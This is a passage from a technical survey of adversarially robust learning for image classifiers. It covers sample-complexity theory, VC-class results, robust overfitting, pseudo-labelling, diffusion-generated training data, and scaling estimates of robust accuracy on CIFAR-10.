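The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm that sets the classifier's weights to the average of label times input over all the examples. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones and those with unlimited computation. With fewer examples than the lower bound, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that always predicts the same class does about as well, because it is right for one of the two classes and no perturbation can change its prediction. For perturbation budgets below d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.034 for d = 3,072, one example is still enough.

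At a fixed budget, the gap between standard and robust learning therefore grows roughly as √d. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55 and √d/log d is about 7. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is 388, seven times as large. These figures show only how the requirement scales, because the number of examples also depends on multiplying them by ε² and by the constants c and c′, which Schmidt and colleagues leave unspecified. The budget also means something different here than in image experiments, because it is relative to class means with entries of about 1.

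### Why the adversary gains from estimation error

With n examples, the averaged weights w equal θ* plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n in each entry. These errors have little effect on an ordinary input, because their signs are random and they mostly cancel in the sum w·x. But an ℓ∞ adversary can lower y w·x by ε‖w‖₁, as in the previous section. The errors do not cancel in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values, so even a weight that is mostly noise and contributes almost nothing to the classification increases this reduction by ε times its full magnitude.

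A rough calculation explains the factor ε²√d. Before the attack, y w·x is about d on average. When σ/√n is well above 1, a typical weight has an absolute value of about 0.8σ/√n, so the adversary can lower y w·x by about 0.8εdσ/√n. The classifier can withstand the attack only if this reduction is less than d, so n must exceed about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, n must be at least of order ε²√d.

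For fixed weights, the robust error in this model is exactly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w\cdot\theta^*-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The following table evaluates it for typical training samples with d = 3,072 and σ = 4.

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 28% | 98% |
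| 2 | below 0.001% | 3% | 82% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.8% |

After one example the classifier makes almost no ordinary mistakes, but at ε = 0.5 the adversary can fool it on nearly every input. Eight examples are enough to prevent this. The constants are small in this instance, and eight is far fewer than the tens of thousands of images on which CIFAR-10 models are trained without becoming robust. The model shows that a gap can exist and how it grows with dimension, but it can't be used to estimate how many more images a real dataset needs.

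### A limit for every algorithm

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues treat θ* as random, with independent standard normal entries. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* is a vector z, the earlier average shrunk towards zero. Given these examples, a new input follows a Gaussian distribution centred on z if it is positive and on −z if it is negative, with the same spread in both cases.

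If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Standard learning succeeds with the same data because small differences in each of the d entries add up to a large difference overall, but an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary remove all of these small differences at once.

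The entries of z have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), or about √n/σ when n is small, and the largest entry is about √(2 log d) times that. The adversary can therefore cancel all of them if n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which explains the logarithm in the lower bound. The attack uses one fixed perturbation for each class and does not depend on the classifier, so within this model it also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

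The lower bound on expected robust error is weak at moderate dimensions. In the example with d = 3,072 and σ = 4, it is almost zero at ε = 0.5, even for a learner with a single training example, and about a quarter at ε = 0.9.

Later work connects the size of the gap to how far apart the classes are. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) of how training data affect robustness, reports a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for linear classifiers. They found that the gap is proportional to the dimension when the budget is close to the distance between the classes, and vanishes when the budget is much smaller than that distance. For Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues derived the number of examples needed from a signal-to-noise ratio measured after the worst permitted attack. This ratio can never exceed the ordinary one, so in their setting robust learning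 never needs fewer examples than standard learning. The gap is in labelled examples, and unlabelled ones can fill much of it, as the next section describes.

### A thresholding step that closes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, replaces Gaussian noise with random flips. Every input value is +1 or −1. The positive class has an unknown pattern θ* of these values, and the negative class has the opposite pattern. Each input value matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.12, a value matches 62% of the time, and a linear classifier built from one example misclassifies about 0.05% of unperturbed inputs. Standard learning is therefore about as easy in the Bernoulli model as in the Gaussian one.

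Linear classifiers are again easy to attack. With the true pattern as the weights, y w·x would average 2τd, and the adversary could lower it by εd. Any budget ε above 2τ, here 0.24, would therefore defeat the classifier on most inputs. Weights taken from a single example reduce the average to 4τ²d and the limit to 0.058. Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a robust linear classifier requires at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. Linear classifiers can withstand budgets only up to order τ. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), robustness to budgets of that order again requires about √d/log d examples.

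A small nonlinear step before the linear classifier removes the problem. It replaces every non-negative value with +1 and every negative value with −1. An adversary with a budget below 1 cannot push any value across zero, so this step restores the original input exactly. Robust error then equals standard error, and one example is enough for both standard and robust learning. Two distributions that are equally easy for standard learning can therefore differ by a factor of about √d in the number of examples that robust learning needs.

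MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. A threshold halfway between black and white cancels a change of 0.3 to any purely black or white pixel, so only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes remain vulnerable. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. When pixels could change by up to 0.1, the new layer alone brought robustness close to the best published results. The original network could have learned the same thresholding filters, so the gain comes from not having to learn them.

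Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Many early defences were tested mainly on MNIST, and these results make success on MNIST weak evidence of robustness on other images. Xiong and colleagues also describe experiments by Ding and colleagues that altered the distribution of pixel values without removing the images' content. Making MNIST less binary lowered robust accuracy, and making CIFAR-10 more binary raised it, while standard accuracy stayed the same.

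### Guarantees for every distribution

Statistical learning theory usually requires success on more than one family of distributions. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner must succeed with high probability on every distribution for which a fixed class H contains a good classifier. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points its members can label in every possible way. Let v denote this dimension, since d already denotes the number of input values, and let η denote the error the learner may make.

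Suppose first that some member of H makes no mistakes. In standard learning, on the order of v/η examples are enough for every distribution and necessary for the worst ones, ignoring a term that depends on the desired confidence. The learner can pick any member of H that makes no mistakes on the training set. This method is proper, meaning its output belongs to H, and it needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best possible method.

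The method works because, with enough examples, the training error of every member of H is close to its true error at the same time. For robust learning, this reasoning has to apply to whether a classifier makes a mistake anywhere in an input's perturbation set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that these robust mistakes can form far more patterns than ordinary ones.

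Their construction starts with m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each of the 2^m subsets of these inputs, H contains one classifier that is vulnerable on exactly that subset. This classifier labels every point +1 except one point near each input in its subset, which it labels −1. No two classifiers label the same point −1.

- The VC dimension of H is at most 1. For two points to receive all four combinations of labels, one classifier would have to label both −1, so both would be exceptional points of that classifier. But then no classifier would label only one of them −1.
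- Robust mistakes on the m inputs occur in every possible pattern, because each subset has its own classifier.

Robust training error can therefore be a poor guide to true robust error, even in a class that is almost as simple as possible.

### Why a proper learner can fail

To turn this into an impossibility result, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs and show by a simple count that a learner that sees m examples fails. They keep only the classifiers that are vulnerable on exactly m of these inputs, choose one at random as the target, and draw the data uniformly from the 2m inputs on which the target is robust. The correct label is always +1.

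1. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m of the inputs that can occur.
2. A proper learner must output a member of H, and every member is vulnerable on m inputs. Its best choice is a classifier whose vulnerable inputs are all among those it has not seen.
3. At least half of the unseen inputs can occur, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least m/2 of the classifier's vulnerable inputs therefore belong to the distribution.
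4. Each has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. It follows that the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly with any number of examples. For each distribution they use, the class contains a perfectly robust member, but the learner cannot tell from the examples which one it is.

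An improper learner can easily avoid this difficulty by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers from the finite class. At every point, at most one of the three outputs −1, so the majority is always +1 and the vote is perfectly robust. The learner is improper because the majority vote is not in the class.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) proves that the failure can occur even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls in Euclidean space and the learner is held to a relaxed standard. Under this standard, the learner faces perturbations of length r but is compared with the best member of the class at a slightly larger radius. A simple improper method works under this standard. It minimises robust training error at the larger radius, then gives each test point the label that the resulting classifier gives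 most often in a small region around it. The number of examples it needs grows linearly with the VC dimension, but also with the dimension of the input space.

The construction requires classifiers with isolated exceptional points, and no theorem extends its result to the classes used in practice. It does not extend to linear classifiers, for which Xiong and colleagues report a result by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension governing robust learning against norm-bounded adversaries is the same as for standard learning.

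Finite perturbation sets also rule out complete failure. If each input has at most k permitted versions, robust empirical risk minimisation can learn the class with roughly v·log k/η examples. Digital images have finite perturbation sets. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 values, so log k is at most 3,072 × log 17, or about 8,700. Proper learning is therefore possible for such images, but the upper bound on the number of examples needed is thousands of times higher than for standard learning.

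### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their algorithm runs a robust risk minimiser on many small subsets of the training data. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly focuses on the cases previous classifiers got wrong, to select classifiers whose majority vote is correct on every permitted version of every training example. Because the vote depends on a limited number of training examples, they could bound its error on new inputs.

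Their bound is about v·v*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers whose answers occur in every possible combination as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so for a class with v = 10 the bound could be about 2,000 times as high as in standard learning. For linear classifiers, v* is of the order of v, so the bound is not exponential in v. Ashtiani and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the best bounds for general classes were still exponential in the VC dimension.

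### Votes that need no additional examples

Two preprints, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026), remove the factor v* from the number of examples. They independently prove that on the order of v/η examples are enough for every distribution and every choice of perturbation sets, again apart from a confidence term. No general guarantee can do better, because standard learning is the special case in which the adversary can change nothing, and it needs the same order of examples in the worst case.

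Both methods use bagging, which trains the same algorithm on many random subsamples and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Montasser draws each subsample with replacement from the first part of the training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability one half, and the full version of their method uses all 2^n subsets of the n examples. A robust risk minimiser produces one classifier from each subsample.

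Voting helps because a single robust risk minimiser may be fooled by some perturbation of almost every new input, but minimisers trained on different subsamples tend to be fooled by different perturbations. To defeat the vote, the adversary must find one perturbation that fools about half of them. Montasser proves that, on average over new inputs, any one perturbation can fool only a small share of the minimisers.

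Hanneke and Shaeiri count the vote's mistakes on examples it has not used. They start with n training examples on which some member of H is perfectly robust. They leave out each example in turn, form the vote from all subsets of the others, and check whether the vote is wrong on any permitted perturbation of the omitted example. They prove that q, the number of examples where this happens, is at most 60v, however large n is.

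1. For each of these q examples, fix one perturbed version that defeats the vote. At least half of the subsets without the example produce classifiers that are wrong at this point. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a mistake there.
2. On average, then, a subset produces mistakes at no fewer than q/4 of the q fixed points. It follows that at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce mistakes at q/5 or more of them.
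3. Members of H can make only a limited number of mistake patterns on q fixed points. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, the number is at most (eq/v)^v when q is at least v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) different subsets.
4. A classifier trained on a subset is robustly correct on every example in it. A subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out all the examples where the pattern has a mistake, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.

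Combining the last two steps gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}$$

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be much larger than v. The inequality already fails at q = 60v.

The third step depends on fixing one perturbation per example in advance. An adversary facing a single classifier chooses its perturbations after seeing that classifier, which can produce far more patterns of robust mistakes, as in the class of VC dimension 1. To defeat the vote, one perturbation has to work against many classifiers at once, so the ordinary VC dimension limits the number of patterns.

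A new input plays the same role as an omitted example, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most 60v/n, where n includes the new input. For a class of VC dimension 10, this guarantees an expected robust error of at most 1% when n is 60,000. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form the vote on many initial portions of the data and take a majority over these votes.

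They also cover the case in which no member of H is perfectly robust. If the best member has robust error R*, their learner's error exceeds R* by at most the order of √(R*v/n) + v/n, ignoring confidence terms. When R* is close to zero, this is nearly the same as the bound for when H has a perfectly robust member. For general R*, achieving an excess error of η requires on the order of v/η² examples, which also matches standard learning. Montasser's bound for this case has additional logarithmic factors.

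All these guarantees compare the learner with the most robust member of H, whose robust error may be far higher than the standard error of the most accurate member. In an extreme case from Montasser and colleagues' 2019 paper, the adversary can turn any input into any other. Even the class of all possible classifiers is then learnable, because only the two classifiers that give every input the same answer are worth considering. Learning takes hardly any examples, but the resulting classifier is useless. The theorems of 2026 concern how many examples are needed to approach the best robust error and don't establish how low that error is.

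### The cost of forming the vote

The factor v* now applies to the number of times the learner runs the robust risk minimiser, rather than to the number of examples. A vote over all 2^n subsets is impossible to compute, so a practical method must sample some of them. The sampled vote must agree closely with the full vote at every point the adversary might choose. Montasser proves that on the order of v* runs, plus a term for the desired confidence, are enough. The 2019 method needed about n^v runs, and each run in its boosting stage depended on the results of earlier ones. The new runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

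For some classes this number is also a minimum. Montasser constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 in which a learner with at most v* − 1 runs has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has. For v = 10 that means at least 2,047 runs, and for v = 20 more than two million. In his construction, the classifiers from too few runs all fail to distinguish certain pairs of points with opposite labels, so however the learner combines them, they give it almost no information about which point has which label. Standard learning has no comparable requirement, since a vote of three ordinary risk minimisers achieves the optimal number of examples.

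Many familiar classes need far fewer examples. For linear classifiers v* is about v, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in v. Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe classes in which a single member can replace the vote. In these classes, for any collection of members, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fixed share 1/k of the collection disagrees. A proper learner then needs on the order of k·v·log k/η examples, so requiring a single classifier from the class multiplies the number of examples by k log k.

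Every run also assumes an exact robust risk minimiser, which adversarial training only approximates. Finding an exact minimiser may take exponential time, and a later section covers problems where few examples are enough only if the learner can search for that long. Whether voting improves adversarially trained networks is still an open question, which Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest for future work. Both papers are recent preprints, but their independent proofs reach the same main result, and the central count is short enough to check by hand.

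### How the two kinds of result fit together

The 2026 theorems are compatible with the Gaussian model, in which every robust learner, including an improper one, needs more examples than standard learning. The VC bounds give the number of examples that is enough for the hardest distribution. This number can be the same for standard and robust learning even if one needs far fewer examples than the other on an easier distribution.

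The Gaussian model is one such easier distribution. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension of d, so the general guarantee is that on the order of d/η examples are enough for either task. The Gaussian model requires far fewer: one example for standard learning and at most on the order of ε²√d for robust learning. In the earlier numerical example, with 3,072 input values and ε = 0.5, eight examples gave a robust error below 1%. Under the bound of 60v/n, guaranteeing the same error would take about 18 million examples. The bound applies, since the best linear classifier in that example has a robust error of practically zero, but it is far too loose to show the difference between needing one example and needing eight.

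Robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning in the worst case, but it can need about √d times as many when the data make standard learning unusually easy. Natural images may well be such data, since networks reach high standard accuracy on them with far fewer examples than the networks' VC dimension would suggest. Schmidt and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation, but also with the failure of proper learning, because adversarial training returns a single network from a fixed class, and a vote over many networks might generalise better from the same images. Neither set of theorems is enough to establish which explanation applies to deep networks. A large network's VC dimension is usually too high for the general guarantee to be informative with 50,000 training images, and real images do not follow a Gaussian model.

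## What more data and compute achieve in practice

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under AutoAttack, a stronger test, using 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications). Most of that improvement came from the additional training images.

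### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues tested how robust accuracy depends on the number of training images by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each subset contained all the smaller ones. For every subset size and test budget, they kept the best result from several network sizes and training budgets, so that the curves would reflect the data more than any particular model.

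On all three datasets, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on unmodified images. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. SVHN gives better evidence, because its 600,000 training images are enough for both accuracies to level off. Standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

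### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training for too long can reduce the test accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. They trained networks with PGD, cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150, and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy jumped just after the first cut, peaked at 56.8%, and then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

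| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The end-of-training figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because robust accuracy still varied by about nine points over those epochs. With ℓ2 budgets, robust accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets. Smoother learning-rate schedules removed the sudden jump but not the decline, and their peaks were lower.

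The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the model saved at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 held-out training images instead of the test set. The ResNet-18 they selected this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that scored best on the test set.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the large improvement that TRADES, a newer loss, appeared to make over plain PGD training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. With the same network and attack, Rice and colleagues obtained 57.7% from plain PGD training by taking its best epoch. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

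They then tried other common remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, tuning each one separately.

| Remedy (ResNet-18) | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (when stopped) |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout: masking part of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup: blending pairs of images | 53.7% | 50.9% |
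| 500,000 additional images with automatic labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the additional images clearly raised peak robust accuracy. The 59.8% figure is somewhat inflated, because robust accuracy in that run fluctuated by more than four points between epochs and Rice and colleagues picked the epoch that scored best on the test set.

Many later recipes also use weight averaging, which means testing the model with a running average of its weights instead of the latest ones. Bartoldson and colleagues use a decay rate of 0.995, so if the average is updated after every batch, the last 200 updates make up about 63% of it. Averaging smooths out the late fluctuations that Liu and colleagues observed.

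Excess capacity does not explain robust overfitting well. When Rice and colleagues widened their networks, robust accuracy eventually improved both at its peak and at the end of training, but it still fell between those points. Yamada and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, link the gap between training and test performance to sharp minima. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that there are large networks with almost no adversarial training error that still classify new inputs robustly, provided that the data are clean and well separated relative to the budget. They do not prove that gradient descent finds these networks, and they conclude that some gap between training and test performance is inevitable.

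### Labelling images automatically

A robust classifier's output stays the same when an input changes slightly, and one can check this without knowing the correct label. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this to train on images that nobody had labelled for the task. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
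2. Let this classifier assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on both sets, with an adjustable weight on the pseudo-labelled images.

The ordinary classifier can be accurate without being robust, since its only task is to label unmodified images. For the third step, Carmon and colleagues use a loss of the TRADES type:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

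The first term rewards predicting the correct label on the original image. The second term does not use the label. It penalises any change in the model's output under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 more images resembling those in CIFAR-10. Robust self-training then gave a robust accuracy of 62.5% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES and 57.4% for a network that other researchers first trained robustly on a larger labelled dataset. Standard accuracy also rose.

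Adding SVHN's 531,000 extra images, with their labels removed, to its 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

The Gaussian model, in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning, explains why imperfect labels are enough. Let the learner average pseudo-label times input over m unlabelled examples. The result is

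$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i x_i = r\,\theta^* + \text{noise}$$

where r is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the useful part, but a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. The noise shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so additional examples can compensate. If one third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, r is 1/3, and about nine times as many examples restore the original ratio of signal to noise.

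Carmon and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning needs only as many labels as standard learning. The number of inputs still has to grow with the dimension, as it does when all are labelled, and their guarantee for unlabelled inputs requires 72 times as many as the one for labelled inputs. If half of the unlabelled inputs belong to neither class, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

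### Generating the additional images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. They trained the DDPM only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used an ordinary classifier to supply the pseudo-labels. The best model they trained on these images reached a robust accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier model without additional images and 65.9% for the best with additional real images.

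Even very poor images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 samples per class, which looked like coloured blurs. Training on batches of 80% original images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging had. Robust accuracy fell when blurs made up more than half of each batch.

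Gowal and colleagues explain this with three conditions that are sufficient for a network of unlimited capacity. The pseudo-labels must be correct on realistic images, the generator must not produce images that fool the labelling classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing every realistic image. The generator may also produce any number of unrealistic images. A network of limited capacity has to use some of its capacity on these unrealistic images, so it needs a generated distribution close to the real one.

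Better generators have improved the results further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used EDM, a newer diffusion model, and generated images separately for each class, so it needed no pseudo-labels. EDM has a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the difference between the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match perfectly. The following results are for WRN-70-16, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

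| Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 57.14% |
| DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 64.20% |
| DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 66.11% |
| EDM | 1 million | 400 | 65.54% |
| EDM | 5 million | 800 | 67.92% |
| EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |

An epoch in the EDM runs covers 50,000 images however large the generated set is, so the runs with more images also trained for longer, and the table cannot separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. A smaller network, WRN-28-10, gives a better comparison. It reached 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, and 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs. Beyond 20 million images, training length seems to matter at least as much as variety. But longer training helps only when the network does not overfit. Wang and colleagues report that EDM images eliminate robust overfitting.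 *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three older generators without weight averaging, and only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting.

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, described in the previous section, applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator on its examples and then a classifier on the generator's output. If 50,000 images had contained too little information for more than 47% robust accuracy, images generated from them could not have helped. Since they did help, plain adversarial training was evidently using only part of the information in CIFAR-10.

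Generated images substitute less well for extra real data when the original dataset is small for its difficulty. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. It rose to only 23.40% when Wang and colleagues added images from an EDM trained on TinyImageNet itself, but to 31.30% with images from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet.

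### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how network size, the number of images and image quality contribute to robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and showed each image once in nearly all cases. Seven generator settings supplied images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. From these runs they fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With P for the number of parameters, n for the number of training images and F for their FID, it is

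$$L=\frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, and it is higher for worse images. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings that were not used to fit it. It failed for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, and Bartoldson and colleagues built a second formula in which low image quality causes earlier overfitting.

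Their best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, drawn mainly from 300 million different generated images, with one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a total of 0.695. To convert loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

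This gives 73.6%, close to the model's measured accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because the line is fitted to accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

Training takes about 7,822 × P × n FLOPs, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for this model. Ordinary language-model training takes about 6 × P × n. The factor is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image and adversarial training adds a ninefold overhead.

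The formula also implies that, as the computation available increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59%, almost one percentage point higher, using a network of 79 million parameters, less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' network. Another of their models reached 71.7% without being trained on any original CIFAR-10 photographs, although the image generators had been trained on them.

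### Extrapolating to human performance

As P and n grow without limit, the robust accuracy given by the formula levels off at 83.7% if the FID stays at 1.65, and at 89.8% if the images are perfect, with an FID of zero. The second figure is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict, so reaching it would require a perfect generator as well as unlimited computation. They estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That much computation would take 25,000 current graphics processors about 3,000 years.

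The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is much less certain than the formula's fit to existing models suggests. Near the plateau, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 24% of the remaining reducible loss. With perfect images, the published constants give 88% robust accuracy at about 10²⁸ FLOPs and 89% at about 10³¹, so one percentage point changes the estimated compute by a factor of about a thousand. The human figure of 90.46% lies slightly above the plateau, so the formula never reaches it.

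The plateau depends on the choice of formula. The second formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the first, which lowers the limit from 89.8% to 86.8% on the same line. Both values lie far outside the data, since no trained model came close to such a low loss or used perfect images. FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful images are. A generator that only copied its training photographs would have an FID near zero when compared with them but add nothing new.

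A more modest and better-supported prediction is that raising robust accuracy from 74% to 80%, using images of the best quality that Bartoldson and colleagues tested, would take about 5,000 times the computation of their best run. Even if the formula is wrong by a large factor, scaling up the current method would take far more computation to gain a few points. But the formula's constants describe WideResNets trained in one way on one dataset, and a better training method or architecture could change them.

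### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The plateau would make sense if some attacks within the budget change what an image shows. To investigate this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of their research group classified the attacked images, stated their confidence, and then classified the originals. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked images.

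On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled about 44% of the same attacked images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the attack had led most of the people and the network to choose the same wrong class, for example by adding features of a bird or a dog. In the others, the original object had become unrecognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

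The often-quoted figure of about 10% invalid images comes from the human error rate of 9.5%, but the attacks did not cause all of that error. The raters were only roughly 89% accurate on the unmodified versions of the 2,629 images, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions. They mislabelled around 290 originals, or about 3% of the test set. The 7.3% figure is a more direct estimate, but it depends on the rule for validity and on three colleagues who knew what the study was about.

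AutoAttack also generated these perturbations to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might succeed more often. The human figure is therefore not a measure of human robustness, and its closeness to the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. The study still gives good reason to think that the customary budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues also show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. If such images are common, adversarial training teaches the network some labels that no longer fit, which could contribute to robust overfitting.

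### More data without adversarial training

Large datasets do not make an ordinary classifier robust to small worst-case perturbations. As a control, Carmon and colleagues trained the final classifier in the ordinary way with the same 500,000 additional images. Its standard accuracy was 96.4%, and its robust accuracy was zero.

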